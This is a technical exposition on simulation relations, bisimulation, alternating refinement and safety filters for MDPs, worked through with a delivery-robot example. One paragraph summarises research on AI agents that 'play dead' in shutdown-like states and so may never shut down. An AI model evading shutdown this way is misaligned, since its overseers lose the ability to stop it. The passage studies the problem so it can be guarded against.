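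The reverse match is impossible. Crossing reaches Failure with probability 0.05, and only Failure can match Failure, but creeping reaches it with probability 0.01.

Chadha and Viswanathan use an equivalent test that needs no weights. They call a set of states closed if it contains every state that R pairs with one of its members. The lifted relation pairs μ with ν exactly when μ(A) ≤ ν(A) for every closed set A. In the example, the set containing only Failure is closed, but the set containing only Goal is not, because R pairs Goal with Failure. The test therefore only requires checking that 0.01 is at most 0.05.

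### Labels, actions and absorbing states

An MDP M simulates an MDP N if some relation R pairs their initial states, respects the labels, and lets M match every action of N. The last condition means that if R pairs a state s of N with a state t of M, then for every action in s there is an action in t such that the lifting of R to distributions pairs the two actions' distributions.

Whether crossing simulates creeping depends on how the designer labels the states. Under the looser rule for labels, Failure can match Goal only if it has all of Goal's labels. If the designer labels Goal "delivered", Failure cannot match it, so only harms should have labels here.

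Definitions also differ on whether matching actions must have the same name. Chadha and Viswanathan treat the choices in a state as a set of unnamed distributions, so an action named "cross" can match one named "creep". Zhang and colleagues require the names to be the same. That rule would still let crossing without a handrail match crossing with one, if the designer also adopts the looser rule for labels.

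Absorbing states need care because R requires moves to be matched even after the run is effectively over. R pairs Goal with Failure, so Failure must match the action "stay" at Goal. It does so with its own "stay", which leads back to Failure. If the designer had given Failure no actions, it could not match "stay", even though nothing that happens after a fall affects the risk. A state of N with no actions causes no such difficulty because it has no moves to match.

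Sometimes no single action in M is a match, but a random mixture of actions is. Suppose the designer labels Goal "delivered" and requires identical labels. A third robot shuffles along the ledge and falls with probability 0.02. Neither crossing nor creeping carries exactly that risk, but crossing with probability 0.25 and creeping otherwise does. Segala calls the version that allows such mixtures strong probabilistic simulation. According to Zhang and colleagues, it preserves the same class of safety properties as the stricter version.

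A controller may also need several steps to carry out what a specification describes as one step. In one of Segala's examples, the specification picks one of four outcomes with equal probability, and the implementation flips two fair coins. After the first flip, two outcomes remain possible, so the implementation's state does not correspond to any single state of the specification. Segala instead pairs that state with a distribution that gives each of the two remaining outcomes probability one half.

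A program can find the largest simulation by starting with every pair of states whose labels fit and deleting pairs that have an unmatched move until no such pairs remain. One deletion can make others necessary, as in the repeated removal of unsafe actions. Zhang and colleagues turn each check into a flow problem, in which probability flows from the next states of s to the next states of t through the pairs in R. A weight function exists exactly when all the probability can get through. For Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices, the previous algorithm took time on the order of n⁷/log n for n states. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to m²n, where m is the number of transitions, by reusing the flow from earlier rounds.

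### Restriction as a special case

If N is a refinement by restriction of M, then M simulates N through the identity relation, which pairs each state of N with the same state in M. The initial states and all labels agree. For every action that N keeps, M has the same action with the same distribution μ, so the weight function can set w(s, s) = μ(s) and give every other pair weight 0. This works even under the strictest rules for labels and action names.

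The converse is false, because the crossing robot simulates the creeping robot even though neither MDP is a restriction of the other. Simulation therefore covers changes such as handrails, better brakes and a slower gait, as well as deleted actions.

### Why simulation preserves limits on risk

Suppose M simulates N through a relation R, and every failure state has the label "failed". For a state s of N, let f_k(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a failure state within k steps. Let g_k(t) be the same quantity for a state t of M. The claim is that f_k(s) ≤ g_k(t) whenever R pairs s with t.

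For k = 0, both quantities are 1 at failure states and 0 elsewhere. If s is a failure state, the rule for labels requires t to be a failure state too, so the claim holds.

Now suppose the claim holds for some k, and let R pair s with t. If t is a failure state, then g_{k+1}(t) = 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise s is not a failure state either. Take any action in s, with distribution μ. M has a matching action in t, with distribution ν and weight function w, and so

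Σ μ(s′) f_k(s′) = Σ w(s′, t′) f_k(s′) ≤ Σ w(s′, t′) g_k(t′) = Σ ν(t′) g_k(t′).

The two equalities follow from the row and column totals of w. The inequality holds because w is positive only on pairs in R, for which f_k(s′) ≤ g_k(t′). The right-hand side is at most g_{k+1}(t) for every action in s, so f_{k+1}(s) ≤ g_{k+1}(t). This bound still holds when actions in M are mixed, since no mixture has a higher probability of failure than the riskiest action in it.

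Every failure happens after finitely many steps, so letting k grow extends the result to the probability of ever failing. If every policy for M has a risk of at most 0.05, so does every policy for N. Simulation also preserves categorical safety, meaning that if no policy for M can fail, no policy for N can either.

Chadha and Viswanathan prove a more general result for PCTL, a logic for making statements about probabilities over time. Formulas in its safety fragment put upper limits on the probability of events, and any such formula that holds for M also holds for N. Their liveness fragment contains the opposite kind of formula, for example that some policy reaches a labelled state with more than a given probability. Any liveness formula that holds for N also holds for M.

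If labels match exactly, simulation also implies that every policy for N has a counterpart for M that produces the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities. Badings and Abate (2025) restate this theorem in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*.

### What simulation does not preserve

Let N be the MDP of a robot with one state, Parked, and one action, "stay". If "failed" is the only label, the delivery robot's MDP simulates N through a relation R that pairs Parked with every state. This works because each state in the delivery robot's MDP has at least one action, and R pairs Parked with every state that action can lead to. The parked robot never fails, but it also never delivers a parcel or earns any reward.

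Labelling Goal "delivered" and requiring identical labels would rule out this relation but would not solve the problem. Chadha and Viswanathan note that every MDP simulates a copy of itself that stops after k steps. If k is 1, the robot stops at Ledge or Corridor, so the parcel does not arrive.

The definition of simulation does not include rewards. A designer could also require matching actions to have equal rewards. If neither MDP has dead ends, an induction like the one for risk then shows only that the best return in N is at most the best return in M. This is an upper limit, as with risk, but the designer wants a lower limit on return. For example, the refinement that keeps only "long" and "detour" meets the requirement and has a return of 3.6, although a safe robot could earn 5.4 by walking.

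### Bisimulation and homomorphisms

The match has to work in both directions to preserve the best return exactly. A bisimulation is an equivalence relation in which equivalent states can match each other's actions. Around 1990, Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to probabilistic systems by requiring matching actions to lead to each equivalence class with the same total probability.

This requirement is another use of lifting. Segala proves that, for an equivalence relation, a weight function exists exactly when the two distributions give each class the same probability. He constructs the weight function by laying each distribution's probabilities end to end along its own line, one class at a time, with the two lines parallel. The weight of a pair is the length over which its two segments overlap.

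Two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose one robot can go from Start to Corridor and then walk to Goal. A second robot has the same moves but can also go from Start into a closet, where it has no actions. The second robot can match everything the first does. If matching actions can have different names, the first can also match the second by going to Corridor whenever the second enters the closet. But a bisimulation would have to treat the closet and Corridor as equivalent, which is impossible because the robot can walk from Corridor but can't do anything in the closet. Checking for bisimulation can therefore reveal a dead end that checking for mutual simulation would miss.

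Some models are equivalent only after their actions are renamed. In a building with mirror-image east and west corridors, turning left in one might have the same effect as turning right in the other. MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran and Barto introduced in 2001, allow this renaming. A homomorphism consists of a map f from the states of an MDP M onto the states of a smaller MDP M′ and, for each state s, a map g_s from the actions in s onto the actions in f(s). As with the morphisms that define subprocesses, a and g_s(a) must have the same reward. They must also have the same transition probabilities after f maps each next state to its image.

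The optimal value of each state s in M then equals that of f(s) in M′. If we assign s the value V′∗(f(s)), where V′∗ is the optimal value in M′, the expected return from taking a in s equals that from taking g_s(a) in f(s). Since g_s reaches every action in f(s), the best action in s has the same value as the best action in f(s). The assigned values therefore satisfy the equation that defines the optimal value in M, and this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1.

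An agent can also use the smaller model, M′, to find a policy for M. It solves M′, then in each state s of M takes an action that g_s maps to the best action in f(s). *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates Ravindran and Barto's theorem that this lifted policy is optimal, and a later result that lifting preserves the value of every policy.

These conditions are strict. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a looser kind of abstraction for reinforcement learning and proves that it includes every homomorphism and stochastic bisimulation, as well as some abstractions that are neither.

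### Restricting a model and compressing it

Simulation can express a safety restriction because it allows M to have actions that N lacks. Bisimulation and homomorphisms can only compress a model. They can merge duplicate actions, but "dash" has no duplicate at Corridor, so any compressed model that keeps track of failure must contain an equally dangerous action. A subprocess requires injective maps, which place a smaller process inside a larger one, while a homomorphism requires surjective maps from the larger process onto the smaller one.

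A model can even preserve every return without distinguishing failure from success. In the robot's MDP, Goal and Failure each have one action, "stay", with reward 0. If only rewards and transitions have to match, the two states are bisimilar, and a homomorphism can merge them into a single state, Finished. The smaller MDP still has an optimal value of 9 at Start, but crossing the ledge now leads to Finished with probability 1. Because the model has no failure state, someone checking it for safety would find nothing wrong. Chadha and Viswanathan's definition of bisimulation prevents this merger by requiring equivalent states to have the same labels, and with that condition bisimulation preserves risk exactly.

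### Measuring how far apart two models are

Bisimulation is also sensitive to very small differences in probability. If crossing fails with probability 0.05 in one building and 0.0501 in another, and the labels distinguish Goal from Failure, the two ledges are not bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) replaces the yes-or-no test with a bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup extend the idea to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) and show that the optimal value varies continuously with the distance.

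For two MDPs with the same actions, one such distance satisfies

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r₁(s, a) − r₂(t, a)| + γ K(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a)) ].

K is the Kantorovich distance, which is the smallest expected value of d(s′, t′) over all couplings of the two distributions. Couplings here may pair any two states, but pairing states that are far apart increases the expected distance.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that the optimal values of s and t differ by at most d(s, t). The proof is by induction on the number of steps, much like the one for risk. If the values of any two next states differ by at most the distance between them, then the expected values differ by at most the expected distance under any coupling, including the one that minimizes it. For example, suppose a second building is identical except that the reward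 for crossing the ledge is 9.5 instead of 10. The two Ledge states are then 0.5 apart, and the two Start states are 0.45 apart. The best returns from the Start states are 9 and 8.55, so the bound is exact in this case.

Such a metric can justify approximate compression, but it cannot express a safety restriction. The robot's MDP and its largest safe refinement have best returns of 9 and 5.4, so any distance that bounds the difference in value must put them at least 3.6 apart. A small distance does not guarantee safety either. If the second building's ledge drops half of all robots that cross it, and the rewards are unchanged, the two ledges are still at distance 0, because Goal and Failure are.

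The designer can fix this by setting the distance between failed and intact states to at least 1, but a discounted metric still gives little weight to harm in the distant future. Suppose the second building's Goal is on a slight slope, and at each step the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into Failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, this Goal is about nine millionths away from the original, even though a robot that stays there forever will eventually fail with probability 1.

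Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, find a similar problem when they ask whether an AI agent that accepts shutdown in testing will also accept it in a slightly different environment. They represent shutdown by states that the agent cannot leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can add a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, and an agent that "plays dead" there may never shut down.

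The positive result excludes agents that play dead. Suppose that in one MDP, every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy that is within ε/2 of optimal and does not play dead shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average.

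## Carrying a safe policy from a model to the environment it describes

A designer can rarely run the removal algorithm on the real environment, where quantities such as speed are continuous, so the designer simplifies it first. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes the usual method. The designer replaces the real ("concrete") system and its safety requirement with simpler ("abstract") versions, computes a controller for the abstract model, and converts it into a controller for the real system. The converted controller keeps the robot safe only if the model and the environment are related in the right way.

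### Why simulation in one direction is not enough

For categorical safety, we can ignore the probabilities and give each action a set of possible outcomes. Suppose a designer has watched the robot creep along the ledge a few dozen times without a fall, and builds a model in which "creep" leads only to Goal. The largest safe refinement of this model keeps "short" and "creep". Their return is 7.2, compared with 5.4 for the corridor, so the agent takes the ledge, and in the real environment one run in a hundred ends in Failure.

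The building simulates this model in the ordinary sense, because every move in the model has a move of the same name in the building. The building also has a move from Ledge to Failure, but checking for simulation in this direction never involves that move.

The reverse check, whether the model simulates the building, would reveal the missing fall but not a move that exists only in the model. Suppose the model represents the ledge correctly but includes a lift from Start to Goal that the building doesn't have. The model can still match every move in the building, so it passes the check, but the robot cannot carry out a policy that takes the lift.

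Requiring simulation in both directions would catch both mistakes, but it would also reject useful models. The designer might leave out "detour" to save memory or, if unsure about the floor on that route, include a fall that could never happen. Neither change would make a policy that is safe in the model unsafe in the building.

### Alternating simulation

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues resolve this in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998) by letting the direction of matching depend on who makes the choice. They were concerned with components that seem to meet a specification only because they restrict their surroundings, for example by refusing certain inputs. Leaving the fall from the ledge out of a model is a similar mistake, because it makes the modelled environment more cooperative than the one the robot will meet.

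*Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) gives the definition for a single controller. Let R pair states x of the environment with states y of the model. R is an alternating simulation relation if, whenever it pairs x with y:

- for every action b available in y, there is an action a available in x such that,
- for every state x′ that a can lead to, there is a state y′ that b can lead to, and R pairs x′ with y′.

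R must also pair the initial states, and Alur and colleagues require paired states to have the same labels. In the example, each state's label is its name.

Alur and colleagues also describe the relation as a game with four steps in each round. An antagonist picks an action in the model, and a protagonist answers with an action in the environment. The antagonist then picks an outcome of the protagonist's action, and the protagonist must find a matching outcome in the model. The relation holds if the protagonist can keep going forever. With the imaginary lift, the protagonist cannot answer the antagonist's first action, because nothing at Start leads straight to Goal. With the supposedly safe ledge, the protagonist can answer "creep" with "creep" or "cross", but either way the antagonist picks Failure, which has no match in the model.

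The environment may therefore have actions that the model lacks, and the model may have outcomes that the environment lacks, but not the reverse. The definition reduces to ordinary simulation of the model by the environment if the agent makes all the choices, and of the environment by the model if the environment makes them all.

Matching actions need not have the same name. Suppose the model wrongly shows "dash" as safe. The protagonist can answer "dash" with "walk", which leads only to Goal in the environment, so the relation still holds. The resulting policy is safe, but its last action earns a reward of 6 instead of the 9 that the model predicts.

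A program can check for alternating simulation between finite systems in polynomial time. Alur and colleagues also characterise it with ATL, a logic for statements about what an agent can ensure however its environment behaves. The relation holds exactly when every such statement that is true of the model is also true of the environment.

Deleting unsafe actions from the model preserves the relation. Every action that the largest safe refinement keeps already had a match in the environment and leads only to states that the refinement also keeps. The designer can therefore check the relation for the full model and then run the removal algorithm.

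### Building the real policy step by step

The relation also provides a recipe for using a policy computed on the model. The controller keeps track of a model state y alongside the real state x, starting with the two initial states. Then:

1. Look up the action b that the policy chooses in y.
2. Find an action a in x that matches b, and carry it out.
3. Observe the new real state x′.
4. Choose a state y′ that b can lead to in the model and that R pairs with x′. Then return to step 1 with x′ and y′.

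Each y is a state that the policy could reach in the model. If the policy is safe in the model, y is never a failure state. Neither is x, because paired states have the same labels. Step 1 always produces an action because the safe refinement has no dead ends. Steps 2 and 4 always succeed by the definition of R.

Suppose the corridor floor is sometimes wet. The model has a single state, Corridor, with the action "walk", while the real robot can roll at normal speed or switch to slow rubber treads. R pairs both the wet and the dry corridor with the model's Corridor, so their labels must not refer to water. Rolling matches "walk" on a dry floor, but a rolling robot may slip on a wet one, so only the treads match there. The real controller needs a water sensor, even though the model does not include water.

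*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) calls this need for detailed observations the state information issue, and argues that it comes from alternating simulation, whichever conversion method an engineer uses. In the paper's example, R pairs one real state with two model states. A controller for the model may act differently in those two states, and the real state alone does not show which action to use. The model in this example has a memoryless controller that no memoryless controller for the real system can reproduce.

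A feedback refinement relation is stricter and avoids both problems. The real system uses the same action as the model, so the controller needs only a sensor that reports which model state the robot is in. For the wet corridor, the model would have to include "treads" instead of "walk", and the robot would drive slowly on dry floors too. Calbert and colleagues note a similar limitation in continuous systems, where the controller has to apply a constant input throughout each region represented by a single model state.

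They also prove a converse: if a particular way of connecting the model's controller to the real system works for every controller the model could have, then the corresponding relation must hold. An engineer who wants the simple sensor therefore cannot rely on a weaker relation.

### When the designer does not know the probabilities

If the designer knows every transition probability, it is enough that the environment simulates the model in the ordinary probabilistic sense and that paired states have the same labels. Lifting the relation to distributions accounts for all the probability on both sides, so every possible outcome in the environment is paired with one in the model. In the building, creeping leads to Failure with probability 0.01, but in the mistaken model it leads to Goal with probability 1, so no coupling can match the two distributions.

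However, designers usually estimate probabilities from limited data, and some disturbances have no known distribution. Badings and Abate handle these cases with robust MDPs, in which the distribution over next states depends on the current state, the agent's action u and a disturbance v. At each step, an adversary picks v from a fixed set, and the next state is then drawn from the resulting distribution.

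Let the environment have index 1 and the model index 2. A probabilistic alternating simulation relation R pairs each environment state with exactly one model state. Paired states have the same labels, and lifting R pairs the initial distributions. Whenever R pairs x₁ with x₂, the following condition must also hold:

for every u₂ there is a u₁ such that, for every v₁, there is a v₂ for which the lifted R pairs T₁(x₁, u₁, v₁) with T₂(x₂, u₂, v₂),

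where T₁ and T₂ give the distributions over next states. Chance goes through the coupling, as in ordinary probabilistic simulation, while disturbances go through the alternation.

Their main theorem concerns any requirement φ about the sequence of labels, such as reaching Goal without entering Failure. For every policy μ₂ for the model, the step-by-step construction gives a policy μ₁ for the environment with

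min over τ₁ of P₁(φ; μ₁, τ₁) ≥ min over τ₂ of P₂(φ; μ₂, τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ range over the adversaries in the environment and the model. The proof shows that for every adversary in the environment, some adversary in the model produces the same probability of φ. The worst case in the environment is therefore one that the model has already taken into account.

Suppose the delivery robot's chance of falling while crossing the ledge is between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the wind, and the model allows anything from 0.02 to 0.06. For any wind, the model contains a disturbance with the same effect. The model guarantees that a crossing robot arrives with probability at least 0.94, and the true worst case is 0.95. If the model allowed only 0.02 to 0.04, it would contain no disturbance matching the strongest winds, and its guarantee of 0.96 would be false.

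Badings and Abate test the method on a simulated car whose state consists of two position variables, heading and speed. The car must reach a target area without entering unsafe ones, while random noise disturbs its steering. They divide the possible states into 320,000 cells and use a grid of 49 combinations of steering and acceleration. The model gives a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another, which makes it an interval MDP.

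They compare three levels of knowledge about the car's steering sensitivity and drag:

| Steering and drag coefficients | Transitions in the model | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| known exactly | 205 million | 0.996 |
| each between 0.8 and 0.9 | 354 million | 0.995 |
| each between 0.7 and 1.0 | not reported | no useful guarantee |

Moderate uncertainty barely weakens the guarantee, although building and solving the model takes 24 minutes on a laptop instead of 14. With the widest ranges, the model allows so many outcomes that its guarantee becomes useless. This is partly because the adversary may pick new values for both coefficients at every step, whereas a real car's values would stay roughly the same. This simplification was made because a model with fixed but unknown values would be much harder to solve.

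They also simulated the car 10,000 times under the computed policies, and every run succeeded. A bound of 0.995 would have allowed about 50 failures on average. But both coefficients were 0.85, the middle of their ranges, in all these runs, so only the theorem supports the guarantee for other values.

### Allowing for small errors

Exact relations fail if the model rounds a position to the nearest centimetre or ignores a rare gust of wind. Haesaert and colleagues define an approximate version with two tolerances, ε and δ. The outputs of paired states may be at most ε apart, where an output is whatever the safety requirement refers to, such as a position or a temperature. For every action in the model, the environment must have an action, possibly randomised, such that the two next states are again a pair in R with probability at least 1 − δ under the coupling. The same tolerance δ applies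 to the initial states.

Both tolerances enter the guarantee. Let A be a set of acceptable output sequences over times 0 to N, and let A₋ε contain only the sequences that remain acceptable if every output shifts by up to ε. For every strategy on the model there is a strategy for the environment with

P(environment's outputs are in A) ≥ P(model's outputs are in A₋ε) − γ, where γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1).

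The designer accounts for ε by making the model meet a stricter requirement, and for δ by subtracting γ at the end. The exponent is N + 1 because the pair can fall outside R at the initial draw or at any of the N steps. If it does, a recovery strategy takes over. The theorem holds for any recovery strategy because every departure from R counts as a failure in the lower bound.

Suppose the robot follows a marked line along a ledge, and the model leaves out the wind. Each step multiplies the difference between the real and modelled positions by 0.9, and the wind then adds at most 1 cm. If the difference is at most 10 cm now, it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 cm after the next step, so ε is 10 cm and δ is 0. In general, if each step multiplies the difference by at most L < 1 and noise then adds at most c, a difference that starts at or below c/(1 − L) never exceeds it.

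If the modelled robot always stays more than 10 cm from the edge, the real robot never falls. Categorical safety can still hold when the model is approximate, as long as δ is zero.

Now suppose that one gust in a thousand pushes the robot by more than 1 cm. Haesaert and colleagues prove that tolerances add when a designer simplifies in stages. Ignoring the strong gusts costs (0, 0.001), where the pair gives ε and δ, and ignoring the rest of the wind costs (10 cm, 0), for a total of (10 cm, 0.001). If both robots start from the same known position, the initial draw adds no error, but the general formula still counts it. The guaranteed probability of staying on the ledge is then 0.999^(N+1):

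| Steps | Guaranteed probability of no fall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

To guarantee a 0.99 probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps, the designer would need a δ of about 0.00001. These figures are pessimistic, since a strong gust might push the robot away from the edge, but for any positive δ the bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

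Haesaert and colleagues apply the theorem to heating in an office, where the air temperature should stay within 0.5 degrees of its normal value for half an hour, or six steps of five minutes. The disturbances come from sunshine, the weather and the people in the room. The authors model them as Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so no controller could meet the requirement with certainty. They reduce a model with five variables to one with two and calculate which values of ε and δ are possible together. A smaller δ requires a larger ε, which leaves a narrower temperature band for the reduced model:

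| δ per step | ε in degrees | Band for the reduced model | γ over six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.153 | ±0.347 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.201 | ±0.299 | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 0.238 | ±0.262 | 0.006 |

The calculation uses the middle row. On a grid of 26 million points, the best policy keeps the reduced model within the narrower band with a computed probability of 0.8412. Subtracting 0.0983 for the grid error and 0.0585 for γ leaves a guaranteed probability of at least 0.6844 for the full model.

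In 100,000 simulated runs, the full model stayed within 0.5 degrees 99.9 per cent of the time, so the guarantee is true but very loose. ε accounts for the largest single part of the difference. Both models stayed within the narrower band in about 86 per cent of runs, so requiring that band lowers the guarantee by about 14 percentage points before the other two subtractions.

In a simpler test with two heated zones, the model had no noise, with ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073. Over 200 steps, the real and modelled temperatures differed by more than ε four times, compared with an upper bound of about 15. Each time, the recovery strategy reset the model's state to one that R paired with the real state, and the controller kept running.

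### Finer grids and larger systems

A finer grid does not always tighten a loose guarantee. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove that the guarantee approaches the best probability any controller could achieve as the grid gets finer, provided that the set of distributions the model allows for each state and action shrinks towards a single distribution. They call this condition vanishing ambiguity.

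Interval MDPs can fail this condition. Suppose the noise falls into ten equally likely ranges, and each range moves the robot into one of two neighbouring cells that no other range can reach. There are then 20 possible cells in a row, and the model specifies only that each has a probability between 0 and 0.1. If the first ten cells are unsafe, the adversary can make failure certain by giving each of them a probability of 0.1, or impossible by giving them all 0. In reality, five of the ten ranges lead to unsafe cells, so the probability of failure is exactly 0.5. With 100 noise ranges and 200 cells, the adversary could still choose any probability of failure from 0 to 1.

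A set-valued MDP instead records that each noise range has probability 0.1 and leads to one of two particular cells. The adversary can choose between neighbours but cannot move probability from one end of the row to the other, so the model gives the correct answer of 0.5. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that set-valued models built this way satisfy vanishing ambiguity for a broad class of nonlinear systems, assuming that the requirement has a time limit and the engineer knows the dynamics.

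They tested both kinds of model on a room that had to reach a target temperature within 20 steps without becoming too hot or too cold. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued model's upper and lower bounds on the probability of success were within 2 per cent of each other, while the interval model's bounds had not improved. The negative result applies to intervals that an engineer computes from the regions the system can reach. With additive Gaussian noise, as in the car example, engineers can often calculate the tightest possible intervals directly, and interval models built from them do converge.

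Fine grids also require far more computation as the number of variables grows. With 20 cells per variable, a system with four variables has 160,000 cells, and one with nine has 512 billion. *Formal Control for Uncertain Systems via Contract-Based Probabilistic Surrogates* (Schön, Haesaert and Soudjani, 2025) avoids gridding the full system. It replaces a complicated environment with a simple surrogate plus an adversary that can disturb the surrogate enough to reproduce whatever the real environment might do. This removes the need to calculate the error between the two models directly. In a traffic intersection example, the paper designs a controller for a nonlinear system with nine variables on a linear model with four, which reduces the number of cells by orders of magnitude. However, the controller is more cautious than it needs to be, because it also has to guard against things the adversary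 may do that no real vehicle would.

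## Why a safe refinement can keep the best safe reward

A safe controller can still perform badly, so a designer who removes actions needs to know how much reward this loses. Removing "short" and "dash" lowers the delivery robot's best return from 9 to 5.4. Whether this counts as preserving the optimal reward depends on which optimum the designer means.

### Which optimum stays the same

The return of 9 requires crossing the ledge, so no safe robot can get it, however the designer enforces safety. The best safe value is 5.4, so the refinement reduces the robot's return no more than safety requires.

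The same is true of every largest safe refinement. The safe policies are exactly those that never take a deleted action. Each earns the same return in both MDPs, so the highest return among them is also the same.

The refined optimum equals the unconstrained optimum only if some unconstrained optimal policy is safe. If walking down the corridor gave a reward of 10 instead of 6, "long" followed by "walk" would return 9, the same as crossing the ledge, so the robot could avoid the ledge without losing any reward.

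For systems without randomness, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that the zero-risk problem is an ordinary, unconstrained MDP on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. An optimal policy therefore never needs to randomise, whereas the robot with a risk limit of 0.02 did best by mixing crossing with creeping. One policy is also optimal from every starting state in the kernel.

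### Changing what an unsafe action does

Many learning programs choose from the same list of actions in every state, so an agent may keep proposing "dash" after a designer has deleted it. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* keeps the full list but changes what the unsafe actions do. A checker classifies each action in each state as safe or unsafe. Safe actions work as before. If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the wrapped environment instead carries out one of the safe actions, chosen uniformly at random.

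Let C(s) be the set of actions that the checker accepts in state s, and |C(s)| the number of them. If a is in C(s), the wrapped environment has the original transition probabilities and reward. Otherwise it has

P′(s, a) = (1/|C(s)|) Σ P(s, b) and r′(s, a) = (1/|C(s)|) Σ r(s, b),

where both sums run over the actions b in C(s). At Corridor, "dash" now means walking half the time and taking the detour half the time, so it pays (6 + 4)/2 = 5 on average. At Start, "short" does the same as "long", the only safe action there.

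Two lemmas connect the environments. One is that every safe policy has the same transition probabilities and expected rewards in both, because a safe policy never proposes an action that the wrapping changes.

The other is that every policy π′ in the wrapped environment matches some safe policy π in the original. To construct π, let u(s) be the total probability that π′ gives to unsafe actions in state s, and divide it equally among the safe ones:

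π(a | s) = π′(a | s) + u(s)/|C(s)| if a is safe, and 0 if a is unsafe.

Suppose an agent in the wrapped corridor chooses "dash" and "walk" with probability 0.5 each. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5. The matching policy splits the probability of dashing equally between the two safe actions, so it walks with probability 0.75 and takes the detour with probability 0.25. Its expected reward in the original corridor is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4, which is also 5.5.

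Matching policies have the same next-state probabilities in every state, so at each step they have the same probability of being in any given state. Their expected rewards at each step are then equal, and so are their returns. The second lemma implies that some safe policy in the original environment earns as much as the best policy in the wrapped one. The first implies that the best safe policy earns its full return in the wrapped environment. The two optimal returns are therefore equal, and for the robot both are 5.4.

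The argument holds whenever safe actions keep their effects and each unsafe action takes on the effect of a safe action or a mixture of safe actions, even if the replacement is not random. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of its actions, so it never exceeds the value of the best one.

### What the proof takes for granted

The formula for the wrapped environment divides by zero at a dead end, where the checker accepts no actions. For example, a checker that checks only one step ahead accepts "short" but neither action at Ledge, so |C(Ledge)| is 0. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by assuming that an agent that has taken only safe actions always has another safe action available. A checker that accepts exactly the actions in the largest safe refinement satisfies this assumption.

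The proof also defines a safe policy as one that uses only actions the checker accepts, so it shows that wrapping preserves the best return the checker allows, which may be less than the best safe value. The paper's checkers come from machine-checked proofs about how a vehicle moves, and they leave a margin for error. In the simplest example, a vehicle may choose an acceleration only if it could still brake in time afterwards, even if its measured distance from the obstacle is wrong by the largest possible amount. This rule can reject an acceleration that would have been safe.

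Another gap is in the paper's theorem about learning, which does not follow if taken literally. According to the theorem, an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the original environment will converge to the best safe policy in the wrapped one. But an algorithm could ignore its experience and always return the same policy: "short" at Start, "cross" at Ledge and "dash" at Corridor. This policy is optimal in the robot's original MDP, so the algorithm converges there. In the wrapped environment, the same policy goes to Corridor and proposes "dash", for a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 5.4.

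The algorithm must therefore converge to an optimal policy in the wrapped environment. This is a mild assumption for standard algorithms, because their convergence theorems cover a broad class of MDPs that usually includes the wrapped environment.

### The filtered MDP

Oh and colleagues build these conditions into their definitions and allow continuous states and actions. They define a safety-critical MDP as an MDP with a set of failure states and a requirement of categorical safety.

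Let Ω∗ be the largest set of states in which an agent can stay forever without failing. In a finite MDP, this is the set W that the removal algorithm computes. Let A_safe(s) contain the actions in s whose possible next states all lie in Ω∗. A perfect safety filter is a function φ that takes a state s in Ω∗ and a proposed action a, and returns an action in A_safe(s). If a is already in A_safe(s), the filter must return a itself.

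The filtered MDP treats this filter as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω∗, its actions are the original ones, and

P_φ(s, a) = P(s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem makes three claims:

- **Safe learning.** Whatever policies an algorithm tries during training, the agent never leaves Ω∗.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with fixed transitions and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
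- **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best return there, then running the policy through the same filter in the original MDP is safe and earns within ε of the best safe value.

Training must start inside Ω∗, rewards must be bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter may change over time. A perfect filter must also exist, and Ω∗ must be non-empty and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Closedness matters when states are continuous, because if a possible next state lies outside a closed set, so does a small region around it, and the agent has a positive probability of landing in that region. The convergence claim also assumes that the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, hold in the filtered MDP.

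The proof of optimality compares two equations. In the filtered MDP, the optimal value satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the random next state after φ(s, a). As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the actions in A_safe(s), since the filter returns nothing else and leaves each of them unchanged. The best safe value satisfies the same equation with the maximum taken over A_safe(s) directly. Such an equation has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so the two values are equal. (With continuous actions there may be no single best one, and the proof uses the least upper bound instead of the maximum.)

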